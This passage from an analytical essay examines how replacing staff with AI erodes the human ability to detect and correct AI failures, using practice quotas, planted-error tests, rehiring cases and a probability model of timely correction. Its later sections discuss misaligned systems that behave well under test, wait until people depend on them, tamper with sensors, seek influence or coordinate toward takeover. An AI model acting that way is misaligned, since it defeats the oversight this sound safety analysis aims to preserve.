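*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) uses a different model, in which workers' skill helps the firm only when the AI is out of action. If workers can't leave for another employer, the firm invests less in their skill as the AI becomes more reliable. Improving the quality of the AI's work without making it fail less often doesn't change that investment. In Gan and Gan's model it does, because people also help to find errors while the checker is working. Gan and Gan's model fits the ten supervisors better, since they sample the agents' entries every day. A standby team that comes in only during outages is closer to Singh and colleagues' model.

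Singh and colleagues also work out what share of the work must go through people, and not just through the AI, for their skill to stay level:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is how fast people lose skill when the AI does the work, and φ is how fast they learn. With the values from one of the paper's illustrations (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the required share is 57 percent if the AI fails 45 percent of the time and 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. People get less practice as failures become rarer, so the firm has to create more of it deliberately. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the formula to radiology and concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI.

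That would cancel much of the benefit of buying the AI. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* also shows that if people learn something from checking correct output, the required share still rises with reliability unless checking teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure. But the rise can be small. If checking teaches half as much, the required share in the example goes from 45 percent to only 53 percent. A company should find out how much its people learn from checking before it reserves nine tenths of the work for them. The study of airline pilots suggests that people may keep more of their skill if they work through the problem themselves while they supervise.

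The decision is harder when staff can leave. In one example by Singh and colleagues, two identical firms end up with opposite policies, and the one that relies on the other's trained workers earns 7.732 per worker, compared with 7.465 for the one that trains them. The AI in that example fails 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later, so the example shows only that free-riding can be profitable. Competition for staff can also lead a firm to train more, because people like jobs in which they learn something, and a firm that can't offer higher pay might offer more practice instead. It would then give the most practice to its better workers, whereas a firm that only wants a fallback concentrates on the least skilled, who are the cheapest to train to an adequate level.

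### Practice quotas

Some industries already make people practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, operators of US power reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep their licenses active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the job. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also requires every operator to pass an operating test each year and a written exam every two years.

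If the finance department copied the rule, each of its ten supervisors would spend at least 56 hours a quarter doing the books by hand. The total of 560 hours is slightly more than one full-time job, a small expense for a company that has just saved 190 salaries. But the rule counts easy and difficult work equally, so a supervisor could fill the quota by matching routine invoices and never look at a rebate.

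Airline pilots have to meet a quota of events instead of hours. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of airplane within the preceding 90 days, which can be done in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the quota has to perform three more while a check pilot watches. Unlike the regular quota, these must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline is authorized to use. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, airlines sent many domestic pilots to simulators for these landings during the pandemic. A finance department could also have many people needing to requalify at once, so it would have to arrange supervised practice in advance.

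Three landings don't exercise navigation or failure recognition, the skills that gave the airline pilots in the simulator study the most trouble. Encouraging practice without counting it doesn't work well either. Gan and Gan recount that the US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016, government auditors found that the regulator was not well positioned to determine how often pilots did so.

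A newer set of US reactor rules drops the fixed number of shifts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant designs its own program for keeping operators proficient, and the regulator has to approve it. Operators take an examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails comes off duty until they have retrained and passed. This seems a better model for AI oversight, where nobody knows the right number of hours. But the approver has to be able to judge the program, and an internal auditor who has never supervised AI agents might not recognize an inadequate one.

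### Planting errors

Airports run planted-error tests on a large scale. Software adds pictures of knives, guns and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed four years of these tests at a European airport, covering 728 screeners and nearly 1.2 million planted images, which appeared in 2.9 percent of bags.

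About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images weren't too easy. This means that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. If a score affects someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The standard formula, which fitted their data well, gives about 170 images for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9.

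The scores also predicted how well screeners caught real weapons that testers tried to smuggle through the checkpoint. This is reassuring because the planted images can look fake. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic.

Planted images also give screeners practice. People tend to miss things they very rarely see, and real bombs are extremely rare. The software makes threats appear more often and tells screeners immediately whether they were right. If a finance department's agents made few mistakes, its supervisors would have the same difficulty spotting them, and planted errors would give the supervisors practice.

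The airport data records only hits and misses, so a screener who flagged every bag would get a perfect score. Gan and Gan therefore want tests to include sound cases too. In their example, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 with 100 bad cases and 100 sound ones, and raising the sound cases to 400 lowers it to 0.16. At five minutes per case, the larger test takes about 42 hours, or half a day for each of the ten supervisors. That is enough to tell whether the department as a whole is anywhere near a 90 percent target. The smaller test, at least, can't measure how much skill fades in a single period, so the company would need to repeat its tests over longer intervals.

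Planting errors in a live ledger also requires care, because somebody has to remove them before the company pays a supplier or reports its results. Airport screening software automatically removes the picture it added and shows the screener the same bag without it.

A department can plant only the errors that somebody has thought of. If it plants duplicate invoices every month, its supervisors may get good at finding duplicate invoices and still miss premature rebates. Taking the planted errors from past audits and from several people would help, but no score will measure how well the department notices errors that nobody expected.

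Counting staff is easier than testing them, but it can hide a shortage of people who can do a particular job. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2025 and the number of listed reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32 percent. Similarly, a finance department could have many people who can check an invoice but only one who can close the books.

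### Simulators and stopping work

Simulation lets people practice without taking routine work back from the AI. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did. But a simulator has to be updated as the real system changes. The newer reactor rules require the simulator to match the plant's most recent load of fuel, and the plant has to keep testing the simulator for as long as it is in use.

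A bookkeeping simulator could be as simple as a copy of last year's accounts with known errors in it. This is much cheaper than a replica of a control room. But AI agents and their typical mistakes may change every few months, so someone who understands the current agents would have to keep updating the exercises. Simulated accounts also wouldn't help much with incidental detection, since the people working on them aren't looking at this month's entries.

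The company can also keep a smaller reserve if it stops work while the checker is unavailable. No errors can then go out, and Gan and Gan note that the required human reserve can be small or even zero. The finance department could probably hold most supplier payments for a week, though it would face some late fees and angry phone calls. It couldn't hold payroll for long. The reserve therefore needs to cover the work that can't wait, which may be a small part of what the agents do.

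How long the company can pause the work also matters. A week's pause is useful if the supplier repairs the checker by Friday or the company can bring in accountants who know its books. If the checker is still broken and no such accountants are left, the department will have the same shortage the following Monday, plus a week of unpaid invoices.

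## Taking work back from AI

Suppose that the auditor finds the premature rebates in January and the company decides to take its supplier accounts back from the agents. Switching the agents off may take a minute. Matching and paying the invoices without them is harder, and the company needs:

- people who can do the work, either on its staff or available for hire
- records that those people can rely on and tools they can use
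- a process with steps that a person can carry out
- somebody with the authority to order the change
- a service that can run slowly, or stop, while the change takes place

People leave or fall out of practice, but the other four can erode even in a company that keeps all its staff. The company may drop tools early because they cost money. An agent reads invoices as data and doesn't need the screen where a clerk used to compare them with orders, so the company will sensibly cancel the screen's license when it comes up for renewal.

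The records survive, but they may be wrong. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that withdrawing an AI system seldom restores what an organization had before, partly because the system's outputs have entered its databases as if they were facts. After ten months of premature rebates, a clerk checking whether an entry is normal for this supplier will look up the previous months and conclude that it is. Frimpong's proposed checklist for withdrawing AI systems begins with preserving a record of the decisions the system influenced. The finance department could at least mark every entry an agent made.

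Frimpong's paper is conceptual and does not measure how often such problems occur, but one of its cases is well documented. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority could stop using the algorithm much faster than it could compensate the families. In 2021, government reports showed that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation.

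A company also adapts its processes to the speed of its AI agents. If they pay invoices within an hour, the company may negotiate discounts for immediate payment that human staff would usually be too slow to get. The volume of work may also grow beyond what people could handle, as it probably did at the software company where AI came to write most of the code.

The person with the authority to reverse AI-related job cuts is often the one who approved them. In the Associated Press' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes employment tests, says that shareholders may have loved the cuts and that executives then have to admit quietly that they weren't ready. An executive in that position has a reason to wait for another quarter's figures before reversing them.

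The reversal time R depends heavily on how much of the work the company has to take back at once, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the work still takes 200 people by hand, and the company has ten and can add 20 trained people a month. It is 190 people short in the first month and 170 short in the second, and it reaches full strength in the eleventh. By then, 1,000 person-months of work have piled up, which is five months of work for the whole department. But if only a fifth of the work is urgent and the rest can wait, 40 people can handle the urgent part, and the company has enough people by the third month.

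### Companies that brought people back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service roles in July 2025 and restored them on August 21, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. The bank made the cut after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was drafting staff to work overtime. When it restored the roles, the bank said that its assessment had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations."

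Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had promoted its customer service chatbot as doing the work of hundreds of human agents. In 2025 the company began recruiting people again, and its chief executive acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that Klarna still uses AI for routine enquiries and gives the complicated ones to people.

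The carmaker Ford is not a very good example of rehiring after AI cuts, though articles often cite it as one. In June 2026 it said that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. Some of the engineers had worked for Ford's suppliers rather than Ford, and Ford has not said that it dismissed all 350 because of AI. The case is better evidence of what it takes to rebuild expertise. The engineers mentor younger staff as well as fixing quality problems, and a Ford vice president admitted that the company had paid too little attention to what its most experienced engineers knew. In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, its best result in 16 years. Ford partly credits AI for its quality gains.

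These reversals show that companies can undo a decision to replace staff with AI, sometimes quickly. But the trouble was hard to miss in all three cases, because callers wait on the line, dissatisfied customers complain, and defective cars come back under warranty. Customers wouldn't complain about a rebate that a company booked too early. The bank also had only 45 roles to restore, a few weeks after cutting them, so the people who knew the work were probably easy to reach. Ford needed longer, but it could still hire engineers with decades of experience.

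How often companies reverse AI-related cuts is uncertain. The figure that most articles quote comes from a survey of about 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, which has described the figure in two ways. Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era* refers to "32% who eliminated positions after implementing AI" and have since restored them, which seems to mean 32% of the managers who had cut jobs. *The AI hiring paradox*, also by Robert Half, states that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions and later added them back, which seems to mean 3 in 10 of all employers. Press accounts are also inconsistent, and IBTimes UK gives both versions in one article.

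The two readings of the 32 percent figure give very different results. Suppose 40 percent of managers had cut jobs because of AI, close to the 39 percent of business leaders that Orgvue, a workforce planning company, found in a separate survey. If 32 percent of those managers restored a job, about 13 percent of all managers did. If 32 percent of all managers both cut and restored a job, four out of five managers who made a cut reversed at least part of it. The first reading seems more likely to me. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked* reports that Orgvue also found that, of the organizations that had dismissed workers because of AI, 32 percent later had to rehire.

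Managers' reasons for restoring roles are more useful than the disputed percentage. In Robert Half's US survey, 40 percent of those who had restored roles cited institutional knowledge that AI could not replace, and 38 percent said the work needed more human oversight or quality control than they had expected. In a Canadian survey by the same firm, 35 percent cited risk or compliance concerns that emerged without a human in the role, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Of these surveys' findings, this is the closest to the problem in the finance department, though a compliance concern could range from fraud to a missing signature.

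Rehiring often happens quickly. In February 2026, Careerminds, an outplacement firm, polled 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that 52.1 percent had begun refilling the roles within six months. But the layoffs were too recent for the poll to include reversals that took much more than a year. Even in that short time, 32.9 percent said they had lost critical skills, and 28.1 percent said their remaining workforce couldn't fill the gap, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*.

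In SHL's survey of June and July 2026, 19.1 percent of US workers said that AI had cost them their job and that their employer had then asked them to come back. Taken literally, this would mean tens of millions of Americans. ETV Bharat's *AI के भरोसे कंपनियों ने की छंटनी* (2026) reports that employers had attributed 121,401 announced job cuts to AI in 2026 by the end of October. Employers surely don't announce every cut, but that can't explain such a large gap, so either the sample or the wording of the question must be unusual. The answers about the terms of returning are easier to believe. Only 6.6 percent of the US workers would refuse to return under any circumstances, and about half would want a significant pay increase.

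Robert Half, Careerminds and SHL all sell services to employers that hire people or lay them off, and they gain from interest in the subject. The surveys also miss the cases that matter most for AI misbehavior, where a company never noticed a problem, because its manager would report that the layoffs had gone well.

### When staff can no longer do the work

An accounting firm in Northern Europe kept its accountants but lost the ability to do part of their job. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses interviews to describe the firm, which it doesn't name. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units kept the books of other companies. This included recording how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. That task is notoriously complicated in the firm's country because a company's accounts and its tax return can show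 different depreciation for the same machine in the same year. If nobody adjusts for the differences, they add up, and after several years their source is hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm introduced software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. It worked extremely well. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they submitted them without examining them further, and when the tax office asked a question, one accountant pasted in the answer that the software suggested. The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. To preserve knowledge, the managers appointed one accountant as the "key user," who attended outside training and then taught the others. One of the others recalled not paying attention during the internal sessions because the software would handle any new rules.

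In 2015 the managers withdrew the software, although there was nothing wrong with it, because they wanted a single system for all accounting. The new system had no functions for this kind of work. The key user was unhappy with the decision and soon left. The old software had automatically allocated the differences between tax and accounting depreciation, and the remaining accountants didn't know that this had to be done, so nobody did it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) quotes an accountant who remembered talk of the allocation function as a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out of the new system.

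The two papers by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues differ on how long the error lasted. In the later one, the tax office and clients began to ask about mismatched balance sheets some months after the switch. In the earlier one, an accountant says it took a year to notice, and the allocations were missing for two years. Either way, that is a long time for a plain numerical error to go unnoticed in a firm full of accountants.

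The firm had to call in consultants from the maker of the discarded software, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. Meanwhile, the accountants studied tax rules and the old software's manual, extracted its forms into Excel, and tried to work out the software's method from its results. Managers arranged workshops, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, skills were clearly improving, but neither paper gives a date for full recovery. The firm then tried to automate the more repetitive parts of the work again.

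This is the closest real case to the finance department in the example, and conditions were favorable. The firm hadn't replaced its accountants, and the company that made the old software was willing to help. The software had also been right for years, so its old reports were reliable to learn from, unlike reports written by a misaligned agent. Even so, relearning one specialized task took about two years, and the problem that prompted it wasn't a malfunction.

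But this evidence comes from a single firm and consists mostly of people's recollections. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found only three employees who had used both the old and the new system, and nobody ever tested their skills. One of the three had never done the work by hand, so she was learning it for the first time. The researchers do not report what the recovery cost.

An American nuclear weapons program shows how much time and money it can take to relearn lost work, although automation did not cause the loss. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for some of its nuclear warheads. It needed the material again in the 2000s to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that few records of the process existed and that almost everyone who knew how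 to make Fogbank had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the program by a year and added nearly $70 million to its cost.

Britain had a similar problem with its Astute submarines, which it started building after a gap in submarine construction. RAND, a research organization, concluded in a 2011 study that the program's difficulties were partly due to expertise that the shipyard and the defense ministry had lost. The shipyard brought in engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, and in 2003 the government agreed to pay an extra £430 million. The first Astute submarine entered service in 2010, about five years late.

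Bookkeeping is much easier to learn than either of these, and many more people know it. But the British could borrow engineers only because the Americans had kept building submarines. Likewise, the accounting firm could hire consultants because the software company still had people who understood depreciation.

### Replacing one AI system with another

A company could avoid many of these difficulties by switching to different AI instead of returning the work to people. If its agents misbook rebates, it can restore the version it used before the latest update or buy agents from another supplier. This is often the best solution for ordinary faults, and it is much faster than hiring 190 accountants. Restoring an earlier version works if the fault arrived with an update, the supplier still offers the old version, and that version can handle the company's current data and tools.

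The rebates are a harder case because the fault may not be in the model. Another model given the same instructions about the forecast could find the same shortcut. A replacement that learns from the company's ledger will find ten months of early rebates and may treat them as company policy. Switching suppliers also changes little if both build their products on the same underlying model.

Whether a switch solves the problem depends on how likely the replacement is to share the flaw and how well the company tests it. Let s be the probability that the replacement has the same flaw, and t the probability that the company's tests reveal the flaw if it is there. The company then unknowingly installs another flawed system with probability

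s × (1 − t)

As an illustration, if an earlier version from the same developer has a 50 percent chance of sharing the flaw, good tests that catch it 90 percent of the time leave a 5 percent risk that the flaw is present and undetected. Poor tests that catch it 30 percent of the time leave a 35 percent risk. If a more independent supplier's system has only a 10 percent chance of sharing the flaw, the risks fall to 1 percent and 7 percent. Switching to a more independent supplier can therefore make up for much of the weakness in a company's tests. But a buyer seldom knows how likely a replacement is to share the flaw, especially if nobody has found out what caused it.

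Testing a new system well requires someone who knows what correct work looks like. When the accountants in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study were asked what they needed from a new system, they couldn't list everything because they didn't know everything the old one did. The firm was only changing suppliers, but it still got into trouble because its staff lacked this knowledge. A few people who had it might have been enough, though. Testing a replacement takes far fewer experts than doing all the work by hand, so a company that can switch systems needs far fewer skilled people in reserve, though it still needs some.

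Tests give less protection against a misaligned system that behaves well whenever it is tested. If several developers train their models in similar ways, the models could share this tendency, and then s would be high and t low at the same time. Conventional software is useful because it shares few of these flaws. The rule-based program that matched invoices before the agents arrived would do less than they do, but the forecast wouldn't affect its output. The company would have to maintain the program and keep paying for another license that somebody will be tempted to cancel.

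In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) studied software incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene to resolve 75 percent of them. Nash searched the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports, for terms such as "load balancing" and "self-healing." The search produced 459 reports, which a first round of analysis narrowed to 189.

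That figure probably exaggerates the need for people in everyday operations, since engineers seldom write a report when automation repairs a fault in seconds. It also comes from 2024, and today's AI agents might resolve some of the incidents that needed a person then. But a company trying to withdraw a misbehaving AI system is more likely to face the kind of incident that engineers write reports about. Automation played several roles in the incidents Nash studied, and it sometimes made them unexpectedly worse.

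AI could also speed up the return of work to people by retraining them. An AI tutor that explained each step could have saved some time for the accountants who relearned their job by working backward from the old software's forms. A model from another developer could teach general bookkeeping without passing on the agents' habits. It couldn't tell a new clerk how a particular supplier's rebates work unless the contracts or records explained them, and the company could hardly trust the old agents to teach her.

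A company can find out what it is missing by rehearsing the work without AI. Once a year, staff could process one group of suppliers' invoices for a week without the AI agents. This would show who lacks a password, which screens no longer exist and how many invoices are still waiting on Friday. A rehearsal in a quiet week would miss problems that happen only at year-end, so every few years it should include closing the annual accounts.

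## Whether correction comes in time

A company that discovers ten months of premature rebates faces a costly year, but it can correct its accounts. Replacing staff with AI is more worrying when misbehavior can become irreversible. Correction then succeeds only if people can notice the misbehavior, decide what to do and restore the work before that happens.

### A simple model

Nobody knows in advance how long any of this will take, so a model has to use probabilities. The numbers here are illustrative, not measured.

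Suppose an AI system has begun to misbehave. People who can act recognize the problem at a rate of λ per year, so if λ is 2, detection takes six months on average. The damage becomes irreversible at a rate of μ per year, so if μ is 0.5, that takes two years on average. Once people recognize the problem, they need R years to decide what to do and restore the work. The system keeps running during that time because the organization can't do without it.

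An organization has to recognize AI misbehavior before the point of no return. If recognition occurs at a constant rate λ and the point of no return arrives at a constant rate μ, the probability that recognition comes first is λ/(λ + μ). With λ = 2 and μ = 0.5, that probability is 2/2.5, or 80 percent.

People then need another R years without reaching the point of no return. In each short stretch of that time, the same small share of the remaining cases becomes irreversible. A quantity that shrinks like this shrinks exponentially, so the share still correctable at the end is e^(−μR). With R = 0.25, or three months, that is 88 percent. Correction needs both to go well, so its probability is

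λ/(λ + μ) × e^(−μR)

or 71 percent in this example.

If detection takes two years on average instead of six months (λ = 0.5), the chance of success falls to 44 percent. If detection stays fast but restoration takes two years, roughly the time the Northern European accountants needed to relearn depreciation, the chance falls to 29 percent. If both take two years, it falls to 18 percent.

Slow restoration does more harm here than slow detection, partly because the delay is fixed. If detection takes two years on average, an organization will sometimes notice the misbehavior within two weeks, but if restoring the work always takes two years, it will still have to wait that long.

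The table repeats the calculation for other values of μ.

| Average time to the point of no return | Both fast | Slow detection only | Slow restoration only | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 99% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| 10 years | 93% | 81% | 78% | 68% |
| 2 years | 71% | 44% | 29% | 18% |
| 6 months | 30% | 12% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1 month | 0.7% | 0.2% | about 0 | about 0 |

If the average is 50 years, even an organization that is slow at everything usually succeeds. Fast detection and restoration raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points if the average is two years, but by less than one point if it is one month, because even a fast organization then almost always fails.

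The same formula can use the earlier calculation about observers. With μ = 0.5, the chance of recognizing the misbehavior before the point of no return falls from 95 to 70 percent when the finance department is cut from 200 people to ten.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the misbehaving system runs until something can replace it. If people can stop the damage by switching the system off as soon as they recognize the problem, R no longer matters. The chance of success is then 80 percent with fast detection and 50 percent with slow detection, however badly skills have faded. So anyone confident that people will always be able to switch AI off should worry much more about detection than about deskilling. But a hospital whose staff can no longer work without AI might leave a suspect system running because stopping it would immediately harm patients.

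Deciding also takes time. OpenAI's responders got the diagnosis of the June break-in largely right within about a day, but advised against stopping the run. If a company needs six months to decide and then three to restore the work, R rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and the chance of success falls from 71 to 55 percent, even though nobody has lost any skill.

Delegation may also raise μ. An agent that makes payments, edits suppliers' bank details and manages passwords can take many more irreversible actions than one that only proposes payments. If delegation raises μ from 0.5 to 1 and also makes detection and restoration slow, the chance of success is about 5 percent instead of 18.

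Controlling what AI systems can access is probably easier than keeping tired reviewers attentive. Chan and colleagues rank lists of AI systems' permissions among the most feasible measures for an AI company to start tracking.

The model is too pessimistic in assuming a constant detection rate, because misbehavior often becomes easier to see as it grows. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that most plausible ways for an AI system to tamper with the sensors people rely on would pass through intermediate stages, and that a weaker AI could recognize the hints of tampering. If so, an organization is most likely to notice misbehavior shortly before it is too late to correct it, which helps only if the organization can act quickly.

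### A system that waits

The model counts time from the first misbehavior. A misaligned system that understood its situation might choose when to begin misbehaving, and it would have a reason to wait until people depended on it.

Suppose that restoring the work would take three months in the first year of automation and two years by the fourth, because people have left and forgotten things. The organization would have a 71 percent chance of correcting a system that misbehaves immediately. If the system behaves perfectly for three years and then misbehaves in the same way, the chance would be 29 percent, even if the staff are as good at detection as before. During those three years there is no misbehavior to detect, and the good record is a reason to cut more staff.

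Waiting has drawbacks for the system too. It has to do its job well for years, as its users wanted. Its developer may also replace it before the accountants forget how to do their work, which would end the plan unless its successor shares its aims. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in the 2019 discussion that seeking influence may take extra computation, in which case training that rewards efficiency could partly suppress it. Another commenter, niplav, pointed out that when many such systems are waiting, each has an incentive to act before the others. An early move would warn people about the rest.

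There is no good evidence that any deployed system is waiting in this way. There is some evidence about whether models can tell when they are being tested, an ability such a system would need. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* cites tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in which researchers found internal signs of this awareness in 29 percent of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1 percent. When they suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behavior increased modestly, so the model may have been behaving somewhat better because it suspected a test. But the preprint also cites a 2025 Google DeepMind study, which concluded that frontier models at the time did not yet show concerning levels of stealth or situational awareness. Carrying out a plan for three years would also be much harder than recognizing a test.

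### Failures with no recovery

A single company with a misbehaving agent can usually get help from outside, as the accounting firm did when it hired consultants from its old software supplier. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano worried that eventually there might be no outside help to get. If most of the economy runs on AI and many systems fail together, everybody needs the same few competent people at once.

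Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because the ability to recover would be weakest then. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong in response to the shock. Their failures enlarge it and push other systems into conditions their training didn't cover, so more of them fail. Frightened people make mistakes as well. Christiano thinks this would differ from an ordinary breakdown of a complicated system because it would leave behind capable systems that seek influence and that people probably can't get rid of.

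This also changes the AI systems' incentives. A system that seeks influence does better by cooperating while people can still recover from a catastrophe, but may gain more from the catastrophe than from good behavior once they can't. Christiano thought that people could reach a similar result without any visible disaster. Military leaders might one day issue an order, see nothing happen, and then find that they depend on the same systems to respond.

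Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other and help prevent one. He compared them to the world's leaders. If every leader launched a coup on the same day, the world might not recover, but this is unlikely because they have no way to coordinate.

Wei Dai replied that a system might still gain influence faster or more reliably through a catastrophe. It might expect people to take their influence back without one, or expect to seize resources in the confusion. He also doubted that this required much coordination. During China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power for themselves without strong agreement. In his view, today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they don't see what they would gain.

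Ngo then narrowed the disagreement to whether enough systems could coordinate against the ones that opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He also thought people would probably reach the dangerous threshold eventually if alignment remained unsolved, though he was quite unsure.

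In the July break-in at Hugging Face, about 700 agents coordinated an attack through a message board they had improvised. This is a little evidence that copies of one model may coordinate much more easily than presidents can. But the agents had no valuable position to lose by attacking, so the incident doesn't test Ngo's main point.

When Ngo later returned to the post, he trusted the scenario less because he found it too vague to separate recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones. It left open whether AI would need to control the military or basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. His complaint is fair, and it also applies to μ, the rate at which damage becomes irreversible, because it is hard to say what one would count to measure it.

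In a 2019 comment thread, Christiano guessed that perhaps a year or so would pass between alignment going badly wrong and AI taking over by force. Using an average of one year, based on that guess, the model gives a 52 percent chance of correction when detection and restoration are both fast, and about 5 percent when both are slow.

Carl Shulman thought partial control was too unstable to last, but he allowed for a mixed outcome in which AI takes over some countries while others solve alignment first, and the two kinds of state coexist.

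The commenter SoerenMind questioned Shulman's expectation that people would use fairly aligned AI to build better-aligned AI. Somewhat aligned systems might pursue the wrong target when asked to solve alignment, so the plan is most plausible if people can check the systems' solutions. Those people need to understand the subject, and an organization may lose them when it automates the research.

### Whether leaders would lose control

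*Gradual Disempowerment* argued that people could lose control of institutions even if every AI system did what its designers intended. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on that paper, doubts that this would happen to the people at the top. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI is aligned, they can ask truthful, very capable assistants whether they are about to lose control, and they have good reason to listen. They would also deal with the same rivals repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. The notes rate scenarios in which aligned AI disempowers everyone as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

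This also works on a small scale, in the finance department. A finance director with a truthful AI assistant could ask it whether anyone was booking rebates early. Losing the clerk would matter much less, because the AI would still be reading the supplier's statements reliably. If AI systems are aligned, deskilling is mostly an ordinary business risk. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* even suggests that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

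But the notes concede most of what the argument about replacing staff depends on. They accept that competition can make misalignment much harder to handle, because rivals feel pressure to keep using systems they don't fully trust, and that power may end up with very few people even if AI is aligned, which is the separate danger of an obedient AI workforce.

The notes also argue that people can postpone work on gradual problems, because they will understand the problems better once they appear and will have powerful AI to help. This is reasonable for problems that people can see, but it assumes that somebody notices in time and can still act, and replacing staff puts both abilities at risk. The notes themselves describe a world in which most people prefer AI systems that play down the danger and dismiss careful studies showing that this is happening. Such systems would not be much help in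 dealing with the problem.

### Automation inside AI companies

At most companies, an AI agent that does its job badly damages the company's products, but at an AI company its job may be to build and test the next AI system. A researcher who reads training code or examines odd results by hand might notice a flaw in the new model that nobody had asked about, much as the payables clerk noticed the rebates. If the current model does this work instead, its own flaws affect whether anyone finds flaws in the new one.

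Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far this has gone. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, though people still supervised that work.

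These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and its own models made the ratings behind the 26 percent. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figures show that Anthropic's researchers do less of the work by hand, not that they have been replaced. That is enough to reduce incidental detection, but it leaves people available to take the work back.

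The newest evidence comes from METR, an outside organization that had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI use, again with a lot of uncertainty.

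METR also found that researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life."

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. That is a real tradeoff, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgment of a few METR employees.

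### Finding flaws in the next model

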